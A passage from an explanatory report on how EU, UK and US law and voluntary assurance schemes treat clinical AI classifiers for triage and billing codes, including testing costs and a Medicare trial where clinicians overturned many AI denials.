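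The list of high-risk uses includes systems that classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients, so the December 2027 date applies to them. Software that recognises strokes in calls to an ambulance service is clearly covered. Software that sorts an ordinary clinic's inbox is less clearly covered, because most of the messages are not emergencies. If the classifier is a device in class IIa or above, it becomes high-risk through the other route in August 2028. A developer whose product could fall under both routes would be unwise to plan for the later date.

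Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which also depend on the manufacturer's intended purpose. They follow an older EU directive that puts much software in class I, where manufacturers declare their own products compliant. The UK regulator, the MHRA, has said it wants to move riskier software into higher classes. Until that happens, a triage classifier can need assessment by a notified body in the EU but only a self-declaration in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules.

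In England, the NHS standards partly make up for this because they apply whether or not the software is a medical device. In its strategy on digital clinical safety, NHS England defines the term as avoiding harm from technologies "manufactured, implemented and used in the health service", which covers the hospital's part as well as the vendor's. NHS England also judged that safety practice for digital systems was still at the second of three stages of maturity, which it calls "confusing complexity".

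### One model, two sets of duties

Suppose a company trains the same language model for two products. One reads discharge summaries and suggests billing codes to a professional coder. The other reads patients' messages and moves possible emergencies to the top of the queue.

| | Coding tool | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Exempt as billing support | Probably a device, because the decision is urgent |
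| EU device law | Normally not a device | Device, normally class IIa or higher |
| EU AI Act | Normally not high-risk | High-risk from December 2027 if it triages emergencies, otherwise from August 2028 as a device |
| British device law | Normally not a device | Device, possibly class I |
| NHS safety standards | Depends on whether the codes inform current care | Both standards apply |

The difference is reasonable for the first user, since a coder has time to check a suggestion but a stroke patient can't wait. A US hospital using the coding tool also has legal duties, and can face heavy penalties if it knowingly submits false codes to a public insurer. Those duties protect the insurer, but they do little for a patient whose record contains a wrong diagnosis that costs the insurer nothing.

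The table also applies only if the codes stay in the billing department. If the company advertises that its codes fill the problem list or trigger alerts for doctors, it has changed the product's purpose and may have made it a medical device. If a hospital connects the codes to its alerts without telling the company, the product's official purpose is unchanged but the risk has grown. England's DCB0160 suits this situation better than device law because it makes the hospital responsible for analysing its own use of the software.

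### Voluntary assurance and who pays

Private organisations have offered standards where the law leaves gaps. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, publishes a template for model cards. Hospitals can still ask vendors to complete it after the federal requirement ends. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. They advised hospitals to set up a governance structure, check tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. They also announced a voluntary certification.

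The Joint Commission has influence because hospitals depend on its accreditation, but accreditation does not require them to follow this guidance. The guidance also sets no minimum accuracy, so a hospital could receive a certificate for having a process to check its tools even if a particular classifier misses too many urgent messages.

CHAI's earlier plan, which was more ambitious and more disputed, was to create a network of assurance laboratories that would test AI products independently, so that each hospital would not have to do it alone. Some members of Congress objected in 2024 that large technology companies and hospitals would in effect be judging their smaller competitors. Supporters answered that most hospitals lack the staff and data to test products properly, and that without the laboratories products would often go untested.

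Sharing some of the testing between hospitals would save clinicians' time. If three clinicians each label 1,000 messages at one minute per message, a local test takes 50 hours of their time, or 25,000 hours across 500 hospitals. A small hospital needs as many labelled messages as a large one, so the burden is heaviest for hospitals with the fewest staff. But a laboratory cannot replace the local test, because the result depends on whose notes it uses. The coding model that scored 0.78 in Kaohsiung and 0.64 in Taitung could have passed with one set of notes and failed with the other.

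A sensible arrangement would be for vendors to pay for a shared test before sale, on data chosen by someone else, and for each hospital to pay for a smaller test on its own text. Vendors would pass on part of the cost in their prices, but this would still be cheaper than repeating the whole test at every hospital. It would also screen out weak products before any hospital spends time on them.

Public authorities can also check AI tools, as Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, has done in a six-state trial of AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by clinicians raised this to 84%, so the reviewers approved more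 than half of the requests that the AI had not. These records became public only through a lawsuit. A hospital that wants such figures for its own tools has to log every label that its staff overrule, or require the vendor by contract to report them.
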